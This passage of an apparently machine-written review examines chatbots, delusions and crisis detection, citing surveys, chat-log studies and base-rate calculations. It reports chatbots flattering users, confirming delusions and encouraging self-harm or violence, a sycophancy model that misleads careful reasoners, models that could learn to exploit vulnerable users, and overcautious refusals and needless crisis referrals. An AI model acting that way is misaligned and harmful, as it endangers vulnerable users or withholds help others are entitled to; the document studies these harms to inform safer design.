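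Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed US adults aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They used a standard screening questionnaire to divide the 846 respondents who had used generative AI into an elevated-risk group of 241 and a low-risk group of 605.

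| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |

People at elevated risk therefore use chatbots more often and are more likely to discuss the subjects of their fears with them. But the survey can't show that this worsens their condition. Someone who already feels persecuted is likely to report it on the screening questionnaire and again when asked about AI. Some of the AI items are also poor evidence of delusion. The item with the most agreement, at 30.7% of the elevated-risk group, was that AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which could be a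 political opinion.

The size of the vulnerable group also depends heavily on how it is defined. In the survey, 28% of these young adults scored at elevated risk on the screening questionnaire, 400 times OpenAI's weekly rate for possible psychosis or mania. A high score means that a clinical assessment would be worthwhile, not that the person is in crisis.

### What happened in the worst cases

The 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied come closest to showing how a chatbot behaves while someone is being harmed. Of the messages whose model they could identify, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and described the user or their ideas as very important in 37.5%. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

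The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages when they weighted participants equally, and elsewhere they reported over 80%. Both figures use a broad definition that includes restating what the user said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does. These restatements accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The figure for exaggerated importance is more worrying.

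The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases).

Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The researchers say in two places that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of these cases, but elsewhere they give 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, then taking revenge with her at his side if he still wanted to.

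Many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the news, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs therefore show that chatbots can respond terribly, even repeatedly, to someone in crisis, but not how often this happens among all users.

#### Reported deaths and lawsuits

The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots by late 2025. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits.

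In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional responses. Neither filing a lawsuit nor settling it establishes that a chatbot caused a death. A trial could reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal tests.

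### Would it have happened anyway?

Increased chatbot use can result from a crisis as well as worsen it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who improved little after six weeks of treatment while spending most evenings talking to a chatbot. The conversations may have undermined his treatment, or he may have withdrawn into them because he was still ill.

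The chat logs also leave cause and effect unclear. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot probably both talk longer and express more affection.

The crisis and the chatbot use can also have a common cause, or several causes can combine. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a chatbot that confirmed a patient's delusions. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several influences on the patient's behavior, treatment and mental state, but not the main cause.

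There is a good case that serious harm from chatbots is very rare. Researchers at Vanderbilt found only 28 cases in more than three years, and most involved an existing condition. The Danish researchers found 38 among tens of thousands of people who were already ill. With over a billion users, even a harmless assistant would be linked to many tragedies by coincidence. If ChatGPT's weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, whether or not they use it, that would be 120,000 deaths a year. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, so fourteen reported deaths can't establish that the assistant raised the rate.

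But these numbers don't rule out that ChatGPT raised the rate. A 1% increase would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year, and a 1% decrease would prevent as many. News reports and patient records couldn't distinguish either change from no effect. The small number of cases in medical records is also weak evidence of safety, because clinicians rarely ask about chatbots and many people in trouble never see a psychiatrist.

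A chatbot can also prolong an illness that would have started anyway, or make it more dangerous. Someone who might have kept a mild persecutory delusion to themselves could confront a neighbor after a chatbot confirms it. The Vanderbilt researchers found that AI mostly amplified existing conditions, but that amplification could still have done considerable harm.

The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The evidence does seem too weak to show how often this happens. Chat logs are stronger evidence about individual cases because they show what the chatbot said and sometimes what the user did next, though not what the user would have done without the chatbot.

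A developer deciding how to train an assistant needs to know whether people in crisis would do better with a safer response than with the assistant's current one. Many of these people will use a chatbot whatever caused their crisis. In a nationally representative US survey cited by Moore and colleagues, 24% of adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. A safer response could prevent a death even if the assistant did not contribute to the crisis.

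### Are only vulnerable people at risk?

Some people have developed delusions while using chatbots despite having no history of mental illness. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant, Eugene Torres, who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

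A Danish man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and didn't use drugs. He used ChatGPT intensely while finishing his master's thesis, and over about eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to a secret movement protecting Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT's replies kept confirming this belief, even after he entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

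People with no history of mental illness can still be vulnerable. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, often in their late teens or twenties. Torres was taking ketamine, and the Danish man was under great strain, with both parents seriously ill. Both were vulnerable in the sense used here, at least for a time, but a developer who protected only people with a diagnosis would have missed them.

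The survey of young adults also suggests that the risk isn't confined to people who screen as vulnerable. Of the 60 people who said AI gave them facts about others working to harm them, 19 were in the low-risk group, as were 53 of the 121 who said it could reveal that they were special or powerful. Some of these low-risk respondents may have answered carelessly or meant something harmless.

#### How a sycophant can mislead a careful reasoner

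Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly from the information they receive. In the model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% confident in the false answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer.
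3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated.
4. The user updates their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

Let $q$ be the user's confidence in the false answer. If the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, a fact supporting that answer multiplies the odds $q/(1-q)$ by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer once they have seen 12 more facts for it than against it.

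An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so the user usually learns the truth. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can do much more damage. When the user states the false answer, at least one of the two facts supports it with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and the chatbot reports that fact. When the user states the truth, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which has probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The overall chance of a misleading fact is

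$$0.64\,q + 0.16\,(1-q).$$

When $q$ is above about 0.71, the next fact is more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. For a sycophantic chatbot that can make things up, the threshold is only 0.5, because it always supports the stated opinion.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was always sycophantic and free to lie. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

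The simulations also tested two remedies, and neither eliminated the problem. Making the chatbot report only true facts reduced the number of deluded users. Users who were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic noticed extreme sycophancy and stopped trusting it, but moderate sycophancy could still mislead them. Warned users had more trouble noticing the bias when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up.

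In the model, identical users talking to the same chatbot can end up with opposite beliefs, depending on which facts happen to come up early. Users can therefore become vulnerable during the conversation, and a test given beforehand wouldn't identify who would be misled.

The model doesn't show how often this happens to real people. Its users hear only from the chatbot and start out undecided, whereas most people start out almost certain that they aren't trapped in a false universe. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that they were trapped would start far below the tipping point, and would have to hear 23 more misleading facts than other facts to become 99% sure. Most people also have friends who would tell them they were wrong. Someone who has cut ties with their family, as Torres did, is more like the user in the model.

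## Whether an assistant can recognize a vulnerable user in time

Software has to detect a crisis before it can show the user in crisis a helpline link, and developers need a classifier to find crisis conversations before they can keep them out of training. Training against the worst conversations depends less on detection, but the assistant still has to recognize a user's state as they talk, unless the same response is safe for everyone.

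### Where the signs appear

Some signs of vulnerability, such as a plan for suicide, can appear in a single message, but software misses even some of these. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports on a study in which OpenAI's health product triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves. OpenAI has said that when ChatGPT fails to block dangerous content, it is usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

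Other signs mean little on their own. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who had barely slept for several days, was using a chatbot heavily, and wanted its help to reach a digital version of her dead brother. Many people lose sleep, grieve or ask a chatbot for fantasy, but the combination was a warning. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy, and doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) later treated her for psychosis. Common Sense Media (2025) called such signs "missed breadcrumbs" after finding that chatbots often failed to connect them when talking to teenagers.

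The slowest warning signs develop over weeks, such as when someone who used to ask for recipes begins writing every night about being followed. An assistant can detect this change only if its developer carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses these notes only when there is a serious safety concern.

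OpenAI says this work improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, on difficult tests that span several conversations. It doesn't give the rates before or after. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, which would leave about 30% of responses unsafe, or from 70% to about 97%, which would leave about 3%. The summaries also cover only these acute dangers, not delusions or dependence.

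### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 show signs and the detector finds 665 of them. It also flags 9,993 of the other 999,300. The chance that a flagged user really shows signs is

$$\frac{665}{665+9{,}993} \approx 6\%.$$

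If a detector for vulnerable users wrongly flagged 1% of 1.2 billion weekly users, it would flag about 12 million people a week by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own detector.

When a detector judges messages one at a time, a larger share of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show these signs, so with the same error rates, about 1% of flagged messages would show them.

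#### A second signal

The developer can run a second test on the flagged cases before acting. If this test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it confirms 632 of the 665 real cases and 100 of the 9,993 false ones. About 86% of the remaining flags are then correct.

Two tests tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may wrongly flag a novelist writing a paranoid narrator, and for the same reason. If the second test wrongly confirms 20% of the first test's false alarms, only 24% of the remaining flags are correct. Requiring both tests to agree also raises the number of missed cases from 35 to 68.

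A second signal is most useful when it adds new information. An assistant can often get that information by asking, for example, how the user has been sleeping or whether the story they are describing is fiction.

#### A gentler response

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after the alarm. Let $\pi$ be the share of users in danger, $s$ the share of them the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other users it wrongly flags. If a response does $B$ units of good for someone in danger and $C$ units of harm to someone who isn't, it does more good than harm overall when

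$$f < \frac{s\,\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{B}{C}.$$

The table applies this to the same detector, using invented ratios of benefit to cost.

| Response | Good to a person in danger, relative to harm from a false alarm | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a gentle question | 1,000 to 1 | 67% |
| Show a helpline number | 100 to 1 | 6.7% |
| Restrict what the assistant will discuss | 10 to 1 | 0.67% |
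| Alert another person without consent | 1 to 1 | 0.067% |

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users is accurate enough for the first two responses but not for the others. A developer could therefore have the assistant ask a question at the first weak sign and use stronger measures only as evidence builds up. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature also makes a false alarm less harmful because it is optional, as Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026) explains.

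### How well deployed systems recognize a crisis

The newest detailed figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis hotline, a medical or mental-health professional, or another medical resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August.

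ChatGPT offered at least one of these resources in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after it. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on depression. But ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%. It may therefore have recognized that the user was vulnerable in many of the cases where it left out the hotline.

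ChatGPT also raised false alarms. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27. The institute warns that teenagers who see too many needless referrals may stop reading them.

The testers who received no parental alerts on new accounts had sent explicit messages for up to an hour. But OpenAI told the institute that alerts work only after a parent's account has been linked for about three hours. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the result is weaker evidence against the alert system than it first appears.

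Testers did receive alerts on two accounts they had used for weeks. On the first, before the launch, they sent 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second, after the launch, they received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. Waiting for such a history would reduce false alarms, but a teenager who discloses a suicide plan for the first time may need help before that history exists.

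The new teen mode also collected less of the information needed for a second check. Before the launch, nearly every response to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about the user's immediate safety, but only 13% did afterward. In one conversation, a tester described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude, by contrast, offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

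ChatGPT displayed requests for ratings during simulated crises, including one late in a conversation about sleeplessness and hearing voices that asked the tester to pick which of two responses they preferred. Turning off these requests at the first sign of danger would barely inconvenience users, even if most of those signs were false alarms, and would keep some misleading approval out of OpenAI's data.

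#### Age

Age should be easier to recognize than a crisis, because it changes slowly and minors are a large group. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week and that OpenAI's system at times classified roughly 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million minors as adults.

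If the age-detection system also wrongly flagged 1% of 1.1 billion adults, about 89% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6% for the psychosis detector. OpenAI hasn't published how often the system wrongly flags adults, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in teen mode.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is active, how their use changes, and the age they gave. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections. An adult can correct a mistake with a selfie, but that check wouldn't work for someone wrongly judged to be suicidal.

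The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether OpenAI's system would move accounts registered to 19-year-olds into teen mode. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing rides from their parents. The system never moved an account. A week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term patterns, but it didn't act even when ChatGPT correctly stated that the user was 13.

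### How a user's situation changes the right response

An assistant can fail to recognize that a response is dangerous even when the user volunteers some of the relevant facts. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice looked much less safe to a judge with the user's full profile. In a second experiment, they added one, three or five details from the profile to each question before the assistants answered.

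The details came from two rankings, one by professionals of the facts they would need to give safe advice, and one by ordinary users of the facts they would be most likely to mention. The top five facts in each ranking had an average of 4.5 in common for health and 3.75 for finance. So people say they would disclose much of what professionals need, though they may be less open in a real conversation.

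When assistants were told five details about the user, the safety score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4 out of 7, still about a point below the score from a judge that had not seen the user's profile. This gap may remain because the assistants made poor use of the details, or because the danger lay in the other nine facts in each profile. Follow-up questions would help only in the second case.

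Knowing a user's diagnosis wouldn't be enough either. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested nine chatbots with simulated users who each had one of five conditions and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each chatbot had three conversations for each combination, making 810 in total. Concerning behavior was lowest overall toward users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it rose when they sought a dependent relationship or help with a risky plan. With depressed users, the chatbots were more likely to enable self-harm if the user glorified their suffering.

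The assistant's replies became more concerning as a conversation went on, fastest with simulated mania and psychosis. The researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored only slightly lower, by about 0.4 points on average, and the improvement lasted for the five turns they tested.

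Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.02, where 1 is the lowest possible. It may have recognized each kind of user, or it may have responded in a way that was safe for all of them. If the second explanation is right, good training can reduce the need to recognize vulnerable users.

The simulated users were trying to provoke bad responses, so the scores don't show how often such responses occur in ordinary use. The researchers also say the method isn't meant to predict any individual's risk. Even clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the automated judge, which makes it hard to train or test a detector on these judgments.

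#### Real conversations over four weeks

An assistant's behavior toward distressed users can also change as those users keep coming back. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analyzed about 47,000 conversation turns with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five types, including distress and requests for help, and chatbots' replies into seven. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

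The GPT-4.1 data came from 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead, and rarely challenged what they said. The mix of distressed and ordinary messages stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the decline.

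Users who scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness also got fewer follow-up questions from GPT-4.1 when they described external problems. On Replika, high-risk users got more questions about inner distress. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small. They also didn't measure whether anyone was harmed, and a referral can be better than another question. But if the decline in questions is typical, an assistant may learn less about a distressed user just as a pattern over several weeks becomes visible.

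### Objections to recognizing vulnerability

Many people would find it intrusive for a company to estimate their mental state. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet at 4 a.m. hasn't agreed to a psychiatric assessment. Supporters of these estimates reply that an assistant has to interpret what people write to answer them, and that a developer can limit what it keeps. OpenAI says it stores safety summaries only for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalization.

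The notes can be inaccurate even when their storage is limited. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. Letting users see and correct the notes about them would help, though someone with a delusion might delete an accurate one.

Correcting a wrong inference about a user can require a further intrusion on their privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company stops predicting a user's age once they verify it. To verify their age, an adult has to send a selfie or identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days.

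Labeling a user as vulnerable can also stigmatize them. A person with bipolar disorder may want help with an ambitious business plan without having the assistant treat their ambition as a symptom. False alarms would put many others in the same position. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of ordinary users each week, about 41% of them would have at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the errors would fall repeatedly on certain people, such as crime writers and the recently bereaved. These problems are a strong argument against permanent labels, but a weaker one against an estimate that fades unless new signs appear. The assistant can also respond to the estimate without announcing it, for example by asking one more question.

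The most serious objection is that a model able to recognize vulnerable users can also exploit them. Better recognition makes it easier for training on approval to produce an assistant that harms only the few users who reward it, as happened in simulation. Companies could also deliberately misuse information about which users are vulnerable. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that findings like theirs could help someone design a chatbot to keep vulnerable users engaged.

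Capable models can pick up signs of vulnerability from the conversation, so a model could learn to exploit vulnerable users even if its developer never built a detector for them. A developer that does build one can keep its output away from any system trained for approval or engagement, and use it to switch off those rewards when a user seems to be in danger. The developer can also send the assistant the same request with and without signs of vulnerability and check whether the vulnerable version gets a worse response. The model could still learn to exploit users whose signs of vulnerability the developer didn't think to include in the detector or the tests.

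### What patients' chat logs could add

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford planned to look for better warning signs by comparing patients' chat logs with their mental-health histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist on the team, hoped to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis. Companies could use these markers to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents. López González wrote about the study before it began, so the article reports no results.

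The records could also help determine whether the chatbot triggered the psychosis. If sleeplessness and strange beliefs came before the heavy chatbot use, the chatbot is less likely to have been the trigger, though it may still have made the psychosis worse.

If people often start writing to an assistant through the night a week before a manic episode, the assistant could use that change as a marker, whether or not the conversations contributed to the episode. But a study of patients can show only how often a marker appears before a crisis. Researchers would also need logs from ordinary users to find out how often it appears in people who stay well. Even if nine in ten patients wrote through the night before an episode, most alarms would be false if one in 100 other users did the same, because few users are about to have an episode.

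## What protection may cost everyone else

A detector for rare crises will mostly flag people who aren't in crisis, so much of what the assistant does in response affects users who didn't need it. Nobody has measured how much this harms users overall. The evidence comes from companies' admissions, small studies and complaints.

### Needless caution

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. This made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems," according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*.

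Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, sounded preachy and made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant first assured them that they weren't broken.

GPT-5.3 Instant refused less than its predecessor, but it also protected users less well on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse on self-harm tests, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. On a health benchmark, the model was also worse at asking about a user's situation before referring them elsewhere.

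Caution can also interfere with treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes four models playing the therapist in 250 scenes of prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately keep their attention on a distressing memory. Three other language models judged the replies and flagged 274 cases in which a model inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services. One model told a client recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The judges often disagreed about which replies were therapeutically appropriate, so the exact counts are unreliable.

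### Losing support

Some people have few alternatives to a chatbot. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI in a mental health crisis, 26% of respondents said they didn't want to burden another person. One respondent couldn't turn to family or friends because they weren't out and lived in a homophobic area. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey of US chatbot users with ongoing mental health conditions, in which 90% mentioned accessibility and 70% mentioned affordability.

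A safeguard could harm the vulnerable users it is meant to protect if it cuts them off. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a templated helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) warns that an abrupt refusal can itself cause psychological harm. Neither paper measures how often these harms occur.

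*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), so a refusal may do less harm than a user's immediate dislike of it suggests. But the sample was small, and most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

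#### The loss of GPT-4o

People can also grieve for an assistant's personality. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the next two days and found that users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes someone who cried for a whole day.

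A Syracuse University researcher analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest movement and found emotional attachment in about 27%, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The researcher concluded that users protested mainly because OpenAI had forced the switch on them. These studies covered people who posted about the change, so they can't show how common such distress was among all users.

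OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had earlier estimated that a similar share, 0.15% of weekly users, showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. An average can hide distress in a group this small, just as it can hide people in crisis, and some people may belong to both groups.

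A developer can soften such a change by giving users notice and a choice, but keeping the old model available leaves its most attached users with the version that may be worst for them. Removing it can push people toward replacements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on users building their own versions, which may lack ChatGPT's safeguards.

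Safeguards that hurt the company don't always hurt its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. If a safer assistant encourages someone to spend the evening with a friend, OpenAI loses engagement, but the user may be better off.

Most people may lose little from a less flattering assistant, since friendlier chatbots did little to improve wellbeing in the trials described earlier. Training against the worst conversations also usually had little effect on the average score.

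### Treating adults as adults

OpenAI tries to avoid overprotecting adults by giving them more freedom than teenagers. Altman (2025) summarized the principle in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* as "Treat our adult users like adults." Under this policy, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing.

The argument from freedom is strongest when adults understand a risk and choose to take it. It is weaker when the assistant may damage their grasp of reality, because they may then be unable to reconsider the choice. Altman accepts an exception for these cases. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that most users can separate reality from fiction, "but a small percentage cannot." These users can't be identified by age, since many people who develop delusions are adults.

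### How moral theories judge the example

In the worked example, 998,000 people each gain one point of wellbeing and 2,000 each lose 200 points. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether to make the change.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and so would favor the option with the highest average wellbeing. Such a person would accept the change, which raises wellbeing by an average of 0.598 points. Gains total 998,000 points and losses 400,000, so they would reject it only if they counted losses about 2.5 times as much as gains. For Harsanyi, that extra weight would be a mistake, since the 200 points already measure how bad the loss is for the person who suffers it.

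The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." One person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. Rawls argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would accept only inequalities that benefited the least advantaged. In the example, a rule that puts the worst-off first rejects the change, however many people gain.

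Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome couldn't fly to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash. But Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, and in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) he denied that it applied to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. So a training rule that protects the worst-off group has the same form as Rawls's principle, but Rawls might not have supported it.

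Derek Parfit described a position between these two in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). On the priority view, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Large enough gains to others can still outweigh a loss, and how large they must be depends on how steeply the moral weight of a benefit rises as people become worse off.

Suppose everyone starts at a wellbeing level of 300, so the harmed users fall to 100 and the others rise to 301. If one point at level $w$ has moral weight $w^{-\rho}$, the priority view favors the change when

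$$998{,}000\int_{300}^{301} w^{-\rho}\,dw \;>\; 2{,}000\int_{100}^{300} w^{-\rho}\,dw.$$

At $\rho = 0$, this is the average. At $\rho = 1$, a point matters three times as much to someone at 100 as to someone at 300, and the change still passes. It fails once $\rho$ rises above about 1.7. But people in crisis usually start out worse off than others. If the 2,000 started at 240 and fell to 40, the change would fail under the priority view even at $\rho = 1$.

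#### From theories to training objectives

The table shows how much each of the 998,000 users would have to gain for each rule to accept the change, if everyone starts at 300. In the example, they each gain one point. CVaR here is the average wellbeing of the worst-off fraction α of users.

| Rule | Gain needed per helped user |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 points |
| Priority view, $\rho = 1$ | 0.66 |
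| CVaR, α = 50% | 0.80 |
| Priority view, $\rho = 2$ | 1.21 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 2.02 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2% or less | No gain is enough |
| Worst-group objective | No gain is enough |

Ordinary training that weights each user equally corresponds to Harsanyi's average. The worst-group objective corresponds to the rule that puts the worst-off first, if the developer has put the vulnerable users in their own group. CVaR moves from the average to the worst-off rule as α shrinks, and its ranking reverses at an α of about 40%.

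CVaR differs from the priority view, though. It gives full weight to everyone in the worst fraction and none to anyone above it, even if the people at the bottom are doing well. Parfit's view depends on how well off people are in absolute terms, and gives them gradually less weight the better off they are. The entropic risk objective described earlier is closer to Parfit's view in this respect.

### Should we judge a risk before or after the harm?

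Another dispute is whether a developer must justify a risk to each person by their prospects beforehand or by what happens to the person harmed. Johann Frick defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a million children face a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children would die, but Frick argues that we can justify it to each child because it offers each one the better prospect.

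T. M. Scanlon took the other side in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), arguing that a low probability of harm affects what precautions we must take but doesn't reduce the complaint of the person who is harmed. On this view, we would compare that person's 200-point loss with another user's one-point gain.

If every user faces the same 0.2% risk, Frick's argument supports the change. But suppose all the harm falls on an identifiable 2% of users with a history of psychosis. If one in ten of them loses 200 points and the rest gain one, they lose 19.1 points on average, so the developer can't tell them the change is a good bet for them.

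Better detection therefore weakens the defense based on prospects, because the developer can then tell which users have bad prospects. The same dispute applies to the earlier comparison between assistant A, which always fails one user, and assistant B, which rarely fails anyone, where only A gives someone terrible prospects from the start.

### Could one response suit everyone?

A developer might avoid some of these choices by finding a response that is good both for people in crisis and for everyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores for concerning behavior across several simulated conditions suggest that this is sometimes possible.

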